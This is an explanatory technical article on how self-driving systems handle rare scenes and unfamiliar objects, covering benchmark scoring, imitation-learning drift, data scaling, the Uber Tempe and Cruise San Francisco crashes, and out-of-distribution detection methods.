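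In unusual scenes, distance from the human driver's path is a less reliable measure of a plan's quality. Suppose a mattress is lying in the lane, and half of all drivers pass two metres to its left and half two metres to its right. A plan that always goes left is right half the time and four metres off the other half, so its average error is two metres. A plan that drives straight over the mattress is also two metres off on average. Many training methods penalise the square of the distance, and under that penalty driving over the mattress scores best.

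Xu and colleagues therefore score plans against human judgement. For each scene, raters pick the moment when the car has to make a decision and grade three possible five-second paths. Each path starts with ten points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

The Rater Feedback Score compares the model's plan with these three paths at three and at five seconds. A plan gets a path's full grade s if it is close enough. Beyond that, the score shrinks quickly:

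score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

Here r is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise ratios of the plan's distance from the rated path to the allowed distance. At 40 km/h and above, the allowed distance is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise at three seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. Slower paths have smaller allowances. The score uses the best match among the three paths and averages the results at the two times, and any result below 4 is raised to 4.

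Suppose the raters give ten points to a path that slows and passes the fallen rider on the left. A model plans the same manoeuvre but is 1.5 metres too far to one side at three seconds and 1.8 metres at five. At three seconds r is 1.5, so the plan scores 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.2. At five seconds the plan is just within the allowance and scores 10, so the average is 6.6.

The score has its own weaknesses. An allowance of 1.8 metres is about the width of a car, so a plan could clip the rider's legs and still get full marks at five seconds. The floor of 4 also understates serious failures. A model that scored 8.5 on nine scenes out of ten and crashed on the tenth, scoring 4, would average 8.05, which is close to the best published result.

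### Results on Waymo's rare scenes

Xu and colleagues report scores from 7.54 to 7.99 for the 2025 entries that came with detailed reports. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079, and *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) later reached 8.135. The overall score is the unweighted average of eleven category scores, so it can rise while the score in one category stays low.

*NoRD* (2026) gives one model's scores for all eleven categories. They range from 8.31 for manoeuvres on single-lane roads to 6.53 for Spotlight, the hand-picked difficult scenes. Scenes with debris or animals scored 7.70, and those with pedestrians 7.78. The gap between the best and worst categories is 1.8 points, almost as much as the raters deduct for a safety fault. *DriveMA*'s smaller version also scored lower on Spotlight (7.25) than overall (8.06).

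These numbers compare rare scenes with each other. It is reasonable to expect models to do worse on rare scenes than on ordinary ones, but measuring that drop would require the same score on ordinary scenes, which the benchmark doesn't provide.

The 8.135 result involves a different kind of unfamiliarity, a change of hardware. The underlying driving model was trained on data from another vehicle with differently placed cameras, so the researchers converted Waymo's images to the camera geometry used in training and converted the model's plans to suit Waymo's vehicle. Engineers can partly correct this kind of shift with fixed rules because they know exactly what has changed, but they can't write such a rule for an object they haven't thought of.

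### How imitation creates a second shift

Many end-to-end driving models learn by imitating what a human driver did next at each recorded moment. The recordings therefore cover the positions that good drivers get into, such as near the middle of the lane and at a sensible distance from the car in front.

When a planner is trained on recorded driving, its small errors can compound. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the camera view changes, and the training data has few examples of a driver recovering from that position. The planner's next decision is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the car further from anything in the recordings. The planner itself causes this form of covariate shift, so it can happen even on a road that the fleet has filmed many times.

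Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a drive consists of T decisions and each wrong one costs 1. Let ε be the model's average error rate in situations that the expert gets into. If a mistake had no effect on later decisions, the expected cost would be εT. But after its first mistake, the model may be in unfamiliar territory, and in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong. Their bound allows for this:

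J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

J is the expected total cost of a drive. With an error rate ε of 0.001 and T = 100 decisions, εT is 0.1 and εT² is 10. The error rate is an average over the drive, so all the risk could fall on the first decision, giving it a 0.1 probability of error. A mistake there could spoil all 100 decisions, for an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is the same at each decision, the worst case is about 5. Driving twice as far quadruples the εT² bound.

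Real planners usually do better because they can recover. If the car is back on course after five decisions, the expected cost in the example is around 0.5. A planner's ability to recover can therefore matter as much as how often it errs, but ordinary recordings show little recovery. One remedy, DAgger, is to let the model drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it got into, and add the answers to the training data.

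The two kinds of shift can add up. Few recordings contain a fallen rider, and even fewer show a car that has begun to brake a second too late and must choose between swerving and stopping. A model that responds poorly to the rider puts the car in that situation.

### Why open-loop scores can miss the drift

An open-loop test compares the model's plan with a recording of a human driving. Each frame starts from where the human drove the car, regardless of what the model planned, so the model's errors don't build up.

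Suppose a model always steers one degree too far to the right. At 50 km/h, this moves the car sideways by about 0.24 metres a second. In an open-loop test, the plan is 0.73 metres off after three seconds. That is less than the smaller NVIDIA network's average error of 0.91 metres when trained on all its data, although some of that average comes from misjudged speed. In a closed-loop test, where the model's steering moves the car, a car 1.8 metres wide would start to leave a 3.5-metre lane after three and a half seconds unless the model corrected itself.

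Naumann and colleagues tested their models in a realistic simulator on two highway routes with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before leaving the road surface. This distance increased with more training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around 1 kilometre, even though the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Making the training images look more like the simulator's didn't help, and neither did a larger planning network. They attribute the plateau partly to the distributional shift that imitation learning creates. Two simulated routes are a narrow test, but the models struggled with lane keeping in light traffic, which is about the easiest task in highway driving.

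Waymo's benchmark is also open-loop, because simulating realistic camera images takes a lot of computation. Across 19 entries, smaller distance errors were only weakly linked to better human ratings. The ratings can handle scenes with several right answers, but they can't measure whether a car would recover from its own errors over the next half minute.

### How driving error falls with more data

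The theoretical curves for rare situations suggest that each improvement takes far more data than the last, and measurements on real driving are broadly consistent with this. For the smaller NVIDIA network, Naumann and colleagues estimate that cutting error 1% below the 8,192-hour result would take about 4,000 more hours of data, a 3% cut 29,000 more, and a 5% cut 273,000 more. Their fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would lower this network's error by only about 7%. They also note that such estimates have tended to be too optimistic.

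The limit is partly due to the network's size, since a network that is too small gains little from more data. A larger one, with 31.5 million parameters instead of 18.4 million, reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used about 30,000 hours of driving data in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Much of the work came from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Open-loop error fell in proportion to n^(−0.188), where n is the number of recorded examples, so doubling the data cuts the error by 12%, and a tenfold cut would take about 200,000 times as much data. This pattern did not hold in closed-loop simulation, where route-following scores kept rising but safety improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

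The largest of these studies, Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to forecast the next 11 seconds of traffic from the previous five. The models started from objects and maps that other software had extracted, so the study doesn't cover errors in perception.

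The error fell as a power law in the computing power used for training, but a curve with a constant added fitted better:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that remains however large C gets. Some of that error may come from real unpredictability in what people do. The limited dataset, overlap between training examples and the simplified description of each scene may also contribute, according to the paper. Based on the fitted exponents, the best use of ten times as much computation is to train a model about four times as large on nearly three times as many examples.

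Unlike the NVIDIA and Li Auto teams, Waymo found that closed-loop driving kept improving too, with fewer failed 30-second simulations as computation rose. Baniodeh and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they compared models of different designs, whereas theirs changed only the scale. That can't be the whole explanation, since NVIDIA also kept its design largely fixed. Waymo's planner worked from clean lists of objects, compared 128 possible paths at each step and replanned ten times a second, all of which could help it recover from small errors. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that an imitation-trained model in another simulator nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes.

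The Waymo study does not report results by rarity. It chose its closed-loop scenes for interest and variety, which probably made them harder than average. It counts a simulation as failed if the car collides, or if it travels much further or much less far than the human driver did. Total failures could therefore fall mostly because fewer drives are overcautious, with the rare collisions unchanged. The study also notes that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates its training data.

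In a small experiment, Zheng and colleagues picked two types of scenario that their model handled badly and doubled the number of examples of each, while keeping the total amount of data the same. Error on those scenarios fell by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling the examples cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%. Doubling the examples took only hundreds or thousands of extra ones, yet it reduced error on those scenarios by about as much as their curve predicts average error would fall if the entire dataset were doubled. However, the experiment used open-loop scores, so it doesn't show whether a car would have driven more safely in those scenarios.

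## How do people and objects outside the trained categories cause failures?

Adding training examples of a difficult scenario helps only if the model can give the right answer for it. A model with a closed set of labels has no correct label for some objects, and the resulting error can affect tracking, prediction and then braking. Investigators have documented two crashes in which such errors played a part, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. Both crashes also depended heavily on what engineers had decided the car should do when its labels were unreliable.

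### A classifier has to choose from its list

A classifier usually rescales its category scores f_k with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r)

The sum runs over all the categories, and p_k is the probability given to category k. Suppose the categories are vehicle, pedestrian and bicyclist, and a shopping trolley rolling across the road gets scores of 1, −2 and −3. The softmax gives "vehicle" a probability of 94%. Scores of 11, 8 and 7 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. A trolley that looks slightly like a vehicle and nothing like a person can therefore get the same confidence as a real van.

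The 94% is the probability that the object is a vehicle, assuming it belongs to one of the three categories. The formula doesn't estimate how likely that assumption is to be true.

Adding a category called "other" helps somewhat. But objects outside the named categories have no common appearance, so the network mostly learns the specific objects annotators labeled "other", such as bins and cones. It may still classify a new object as a vehicle if the object looks more like a vehicle than a bin. Engineers must also decide how the car should respond to objects classified as "other", and Uber's choice mattered in the Tempe crash.

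Some detectors compute a separate yes-or-no score for each category, so they are not forced to choose one for every object. But an object that scores low in every category falls below the detection threshold, and the planner never receives it.

### Unlabelled objects become background

A detector also has to learn where there are no objects. Annotators draw boxes around objects in the trained categories, and training usually treats the rest of the image as background. A common loss for a background region is −log(1 − s), where s is the detector's score, between 0 and 1, for the presence of an object.

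Suppose a stroller appears in a training image, but the label set has no category for strollers. The loss is 2.3 if the detector gives the stroller a score of 0.9 and only 0.1 if the score is 0.1, so training lowers the score for strollers every time one appears. Training on the categories in the nuScenes benchmark, which leaves out strollers and debris, can have this effect.

Adding more training data makes these failures worse if objects outside the trained categories remain unlabeled. A fleet that records 1,000 strollers and labels none of them has 1,000 examples that teach the detector to ignore strollers. An object that never appeared in the recordings could even be easier to detect, because the detector hasn't been trained to ignore it.

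Inconsistent labels cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose annotators box 30% of the people lying on the ground and miss the rest, and the network can't tell the two groups apart. Its average loss on these people is

−0.3 log s − 0.7 log(1 − s)

which is smallest at s = 0.3. If the software keeps only boxes with a score above 0.5, it will discard every one of them. Longer training doesn't help, because it only brings the score closer to 0.3.

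Developers can reduce the damage by leaving doubtful regions out of the training loss. A detector may also pick up a stroller because it shares features, such as wheels, with a labelled category. Even when the detector draws no box, the lidar still returns points from the stroller, so other software can treat the space as occupied.

### High confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, give high confidence to inputs very different from their training data, where low confidence would be preferable. A ReLU is a function inside the network that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

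A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every category score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the score for category k is

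f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The score with the steepest slope pulls away from the others as α grows, and its softmax probability approaches 1. With two categories whose slopes differ by 0.5, and equal constants, the confidence is 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The proof requires that no two categories have the same v_k, which Hein and colleagues expect to hold in almost any normally trained network.

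Pixels have a maximum brightness, so images can't grow without limit and the theorem does not apply directly to cameras, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats. Hein and colleagues also scaled up random noise until each of four networks was 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%.

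Their tests on real photographs are more relevant to driving. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in small photographs. They then measured its average confidence on other images, before and after adding a training step that penalised high confidence on noise.

| Test images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, with the noise penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The ten familiar kinds | 94.9% | 94.8% |
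| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Objects of other kinds | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |

The network was less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and methods that compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score build on this difference. But the two ranges of confidence overlap heavily. With ordinary training, a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images would also accept 71.5% of the photographs of other kinds of object.

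The noise penalty worked very well on noise and quite well on house numbers, but did nothing for photographs of unfamiliar objects. A strange object on the road is more like those photographs, because the same camera records it in the same light as everything else. These were small networks from 2018, so the percentages don't apply to a modern driving system. The theorem is probably less relevant to driving than the results in the table, because the dangerous inputs on a road are seldom far from the training data in the sense the proof requires.

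### How a wrong label spreads

A label that changes from frame to frame can do more harm than one that is consistently wrong if the software starts a new track at each change, because it then discards the object's earlier positions. The tracker needs at least two positions to estimate velocity, and each has some error. If each position can be off by 10 centimetres, two readings a tenth of a second apart can give a speed that is wrong by 2 metres a second, which is faster than most people walk. With readings a full second apart, the speed is wrong by at most 0.2 metres a second.

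A wrong label can also make the forecast of an object's motion wrong, because the forecast depends on the label. If the label alternates between "bicycle" and "unknown", the forecast can alternate between a moving object and a stationary one. Both forecasts may place the object outside the car's path even if it is heading into it.

A more cautious design considers several possible labels for an object and plans for the worst plausible one. The car would then brake more often for harmless objects, and braking hard is dangerous with traffic behind.

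### People who don't fit the pedestrian category

"Pedestrian" covers a much wider range of shapes than most other categories, and the mechanisms above can affect people as well as objects. A wheelchair user has a seated outline and two large wheels, which in training data appear mostly on bicycles. A costume can hide the shape of the head and shoulders. Someone carrying a mattress or standing behind a parked car may be visible only as a pair of legs.

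Children are also smaller than adults. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. Suppose a detector needs a figure to be a certain number of pixels tall, and an adult of 1.7 metres reaches that size at 60 metres. A child of 1.1 metres reaches it at 39 metres. At 50 km/h, the car covers the 21-metre difference in 1.5 seconds, so it would detect the child that much later than the adult.

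A detector trained on enough varied examples might handle all these people well, but developers can't confirm that from an overall pedestrian score, because the rarer groups barely affect it. Nor can they compare results for children and adults on a benchmark that merges the two, as nuScenes does. To find such gaps, they have to label the groups separately and test the detector on each one at the distances where the car must start braking.

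### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents.

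The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other" (unknown), and it gave her every label except "pedestrian".

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
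| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving in the car's lane, fully in its path |

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the system normally predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its label. For example, it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. When the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an object labeled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

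The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the system discarded the record of her movement each time it changed her label. When it forecast 2.5 seconds before impact that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, it based that forecast on only a tenth of a second of tracking history.

A single correct label might not have been enough for the system to predict a crossing. The system assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from a person's measured velocity, and only while it kept labeling them a pedestrian.

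One passage in the final report attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk. This seems inconsistent with the rules, in which crosswalks affected goals but had no stated effect on labels. The report's later analysis is clearer because it treats the failure to identify her, the discarded history and the missing goal for people who cross between junctions as separate problems.

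### The last second and a half

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system treated the woman as a stationary object and planned to steer to the right of her. At 1.2 seconds, it labelled her a bicycle moving into the car's lane. The planned manoeuvre could no longer avoid her, and the system registered an emergency.

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber called the delay action suppression and said it was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms.

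After that second, the permitted braking still could not prevent a collision. The engineers had designed the system to sound an alert and slow down gradually in such cases, so it did not brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

The second in which the car suppressed braking probably mattered less than the four seconds before it. Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the suppression began. If it had braked immediately within its own limits, it would still have hit her at about 50 km/h or more, because the braking force could not build up fast enough. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away. With a correct forecast then, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within the same limits.

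### Who and what was at fault in Tempe

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

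They also held Uber responsible for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failing to guard against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The report's other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there, with drugs in her system, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

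The Volvo's factory-installed automatic emergency braking could respond to pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is optimistic. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, produced better evidence with a physical test on a closed course. It sent a standard Volvo of the same model towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before the impact.

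The technology of 2017 could therefore handle a person pushing a bicycle. But emergency braking is easier than automated driving because it only has to respond to an imminent collision, not plan a whole drive.

### A gap in the data or a choice of design?

The unstable labels may reflect a gap in the training data. A model trained mostly on people without bicycles and people riding them could have trouble with a person walking beside a bicycle. This is only a guess, because the NTSB's technical account describes the rules for labels and forecasts but not the classifier's training examples.

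Lack of exposure does not explain the rest of the failure well. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions, and the company trained them to prepare for it, but the engineers had not built this hazard into the system's goals. They also designed the system to discard an object's history, treat every "other" as stationary and suppress the brakes. Better labels would have made these choices less dangerous, but the engineers could have changed the design without collecting new images.

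By the time Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed. The software could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash that the car couldn't avoid. It raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay active.

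Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. It told the NTSB that the new version labelled the woman correctly from about 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had already studied closely. The new version also included other changes, so the test can't separate the improvement due to better recognition from the improvement due to better rules.

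Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not caused more false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 40 km/h at the time, so this is weak evidence about the faster roads it had designed the suppression for.

### What the Cruise robotaxi detected

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), investigators found that the robotaxi in the San Francisco crash had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before a human-driven car struck her and threw her into the robotaxi's path.

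Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the robotaxi, hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published a redacted copy of the analysis with a law firm's review of Cruise's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses both documents to reconstruct the events of 2 October 2023. Because Cruise paid for the analysis and redacted parts of it, the evidence is less independent than the NTSB's evidence on Tempe.

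A robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had set off side by side from a green light when a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the signal. A learned prediction model forecast that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane in time, and the robotaxi kept accelerating, from about 9 to 22 km/h, while she crossed that lane. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's forecasts for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility.

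The Nissan struck her at 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. About a second after the first impact, the robotaxi's software dropped its track of her, then classified and tracked her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. If the robotaxi had started to brake at that moment, it would have missed her.

The robotaxi's software last labelled the woman a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. It sent the command to brake and steer 0.05 seconds later because it had detected that the space ahead was occupied, although it could not reliably classify what was there. The command came too late to slow the car much, and the car hit her at 30 km/h.

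There are probably few recordings of people in the second after a car hits them, so an unfamiliar posture may have contributed to the software losing track of the pedestrian, though the published findings don't establish this. Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect a car to track someone through such an impact. Koopman answers that the software had already tracked her until she stopped in a traffic lane, and that some drivers would have braked or swerved. Exponent partly supports him, since it listed the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor. A rule that slows the car when a tracked person disappears next to a sudden collision would not depend on recognising unusual postures.

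### Why it pulled over with a person beneath the car

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman, and the car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her roughly 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h.

The main reason was that the software also mislabeled the collision, classifying a frontal impact as a side impact. It inferred where the car had been hit from the positions of tracked objects just before the impact. By then the tracking was intermittent, and the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar. The software's response to a side impact was to pull the car over out of traffic instead of stopping where it was.

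The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. It therefore tried to pull over when it had little reason to move.

Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body then resisted the car's motion and made a wheel spin. The software registered this as a problem with the car's movement and brought it to a gradual stop 8.8 seconds after the impact, without recognising that anyone was underneath. Without that response, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over.

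Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the components apparently worked as Cruise had designed them. The pullover was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, but as Koopman points out, the standard that defines that term doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as possible. The car had already stopped, and it made the woman's situation worse when it moved again. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

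In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, that after certain collisions the software could make a car try to pull over when it should not. This could happen when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path.

More training images of people under or against a car might help a system recognise this situation, but such images are scarce, and the sensors have a poor view of the area. Koopman instead proposes that a car that may have hit someone should stay still until at least a remote operator has approved further movement. Cruise's cars had already drawn complaints in San Francisco for obstructing traffic and emergency crews, and waiting after every bump would make them do so more often. But the rule would have kept this car still even if its software never identified what was underneath.

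## How do methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs work?

A self-driving car can't stop in ordinary traffic for every object it is unsure about, so its software needs a way to detect when its labels for objects are unreliable. Most methods compute an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, a number that should be higher for less familiar inputs.

### A score and a threshold

An engineer first decides whether to score whole images, detected objects, pixels or lidar points. Fog changes nearly every pixel, so one score per image may be enough to detect it. But a box on the road that covers 20 by 20 pixels takes up only 0.02% of a 2048 by 1024 image, so it would barely change a score averaged over the image. Schmidt and colleagues therefore run two detectors side by side, one that scores the whole image for covariate shift and one that scores each pixel for unknown objects.

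The engineer then chooses a threshold λ, and the software flags any input whose score s(x) exceeds it. A common way to set λ is to score a held-out set of familiar inputs and pick the value that 95% of them fall below. About 5% of familiar inputs will then cause false alarms, as long as conditions stay the same. This method doesn't require unfamiliar examples, but without them it doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch.

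### Scores from the classifier's own outputs

The cheapest methods reuse the category scores f_k, or logits, that a classifier already computes. With p_k as the softmax probability of category k, three common OOD scores are:

- Maximum softmax probability: s(x) = 1 − max p_k
- Entropy: s(x) = −Σ p_k log p_k
- Energy: s(x) = −log Σ e^(f_k)

Softmax probability and entropy both measure how undecided a classifier is between its categories, such as pedestrian, bicyclist and vehicle. Energy is high when every category gets a low score.

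| Input | Logits | Top probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | 0.01 | −8.0 |
| Unfamiliar object | (2, −4, −5) | 0.997 | 0.02 | −2.0 |
| Person walking a bicycle | (8, 7.9, 0) | 0.525 | 0.69 | −8.6 |

For the pedestrian, e^8 + e^1 + e^0 is about 2,985, and its logarithm is 8.0. For the unfamiliar object, the corresponding sum is about 7.4, and its logarithm is 2.0. The softmax formula divides by this sum, so the 400-fold difference disappears from the probabilities. A threshold on probability or entropy would pass the unfamiliar object and flag the person walking the bicycle, who is hard to label but resembles two known categories. A threshold on energy would flag the unfamiliar object and pass the person. A planner could use both warnings, since they indicate different problems.

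Energy fails to detect an unfamiliar object that gets a high logit for some category. The shopping trolley classified as a vehicle with 94% softmax confidence has an energy of −1.1 if its logits are 1, −2 and −3, but −11.1 if they are 11, 8 and 7. Nothing in ordinary training prevents the higher logits. By the theorem on ReLU networks, energy can also fall without limit as an input moves away from the training data.

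Some categories get higher logits than others. The standardised max logit corrects for this by comparing the top logit with its usual mean and spread for that category. De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* that scores of this type work with an existing network. Many recent versions, however, also retrain the network on examples of unfamiliar objects.

### Distance from the training data

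Other methods use a network's features, the list of numbers z that it computes for an input before the category scores. If the features of familiar inputs form clusters, an input whose features are far from every cluster may be unfamiliar.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z is from the mean μ_c of category c, in units of that category's own spread:

d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Σ_c is the covariance matrix of category c's features, which records how much they vary and how they vary together. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score is the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the input to any category's mean. Suppose a category's features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another. A point 5 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 5 if it lies in the narrow direction and 0.5 if it lies in the wide one.

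A single mean is often too simple to represent a category. Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) note in *PixOOD* that a car's wheels and windscreen look very different, though both are labelled "car". A point halfway between their clusters would be close to the category's mean but unlike any part of a real car.

A nearest-neighbour method avoids this by measuring the distance from z to the closest stored training examples. But Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, and cutting each into about 8,000 patches would yield some 24 million feature vectors to search. Vojíř and colleagues reduce them to at most 1,000 typical examples, or prototypes, per category. Schmidt and colleagues score whole images using nearest neighbours and mixtures of Gaussian distributions.

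Distance-based methods can only detect differences that the network's features preserve. If a network learned to label people without recording their posture, a fallen rider will have nearly the same features as a standing one. These methods also commonly flag familiar objects as unfamiliar, such as a car whose unusual paint pattern places it far from every prototype.

### Disagreement between models

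An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. They tend to agree where the training data constrained them and may differ elsewhere. Dropout sampling imitates an ensemble by running one network several times on the same input, each time with a different random set of its units switched off.

With M networks, p_m as the probabilities from network m and p̄ as their average, the disagreement is

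I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

where H is entropy. Suppose four networks classify a distant figure. If each gives "pedestrian" and "bicyclist" a probability of 50%, the average entropy is 0.69, the entropy of the average is also 0.69, and I is zero. The networks agree that the image is ambiguous, perhaps because the figure is only a few pixels tall. If two networks are certain it's a pedestrian and two are certain it's a bicyclist, the averaged probabilities are again 50% each, but I is 0.69.

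Collecting more similar images reduces uncertainty from lack of data (epistemic uncertainty) but not uncertainty from noise (aleatoric uncertainty). Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, so it is the more useful signal for finding unfamiliar objects.

Ensembles and dropout sampling both need several passes through a network for every camera frame, which Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, describe as computationally demanding in practice. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same errors. If all four learned from that data to treat strollers as background, they will all miss a stroller, and *I* will be close to zero.

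An alternative that takes less computation is to train one network to output an amount of evidence κ_k for each of K categories. Schmidt and colleagues describe methods that use u = K / Σ κ_k as the uncertainty. With three categories, evidence of (10, 10, 10) and of (1, 1, 1) both give each category a probability of one third. But u is 0.1 in the first case, which indicates a familiar ambiguity, and 1 in the second, which indicates hardly any evidence. The evidence is the output of a trained network, so it can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

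### Training with stand-in outliers

Developers can also train a network to give low category scores to unfamiliar objects. Real anomalies are scarce, so they train on substitutes. Nayal and colleagues cut objects out of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and pasted them at random into Cityscapes street scenes. They trained the network to lower every known category's score on the pasted pixels.

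Earlier methods of this kind made networks worse at recognising familiar categories. Nayal and colleagues avoided that by changing only the final layers, which hold 0.21% of the network's parameters.

Vojíř and colleagues object that using a stand-in assumes what anomalies look like, which defeats the purpose of looking for them. In their comparison on two road benchmarks, outlier training raised the average precision of Nayal's method, a summary of its accuracy over all thresholds, from 82% to 89%, but PixOOD reached 95% without any outliers. Some of the gain from outlier training may come from overlap with the test, since COCO contains many dogs, horses and cows, and the obstacles in RoadAnomaly, one of the two benchmarks, include animals.

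In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that a network trained on pasted objects learns to find unusual textures. It may then miss a rubbish bin in the lane, because bins are a normal sight beside the road. They therefore took objects from the Cityscapes scenes themselves and moved them onto the road. Human reviewers removed images in which the object floated or had the wrong perspective, which left more than 6,000 for training.

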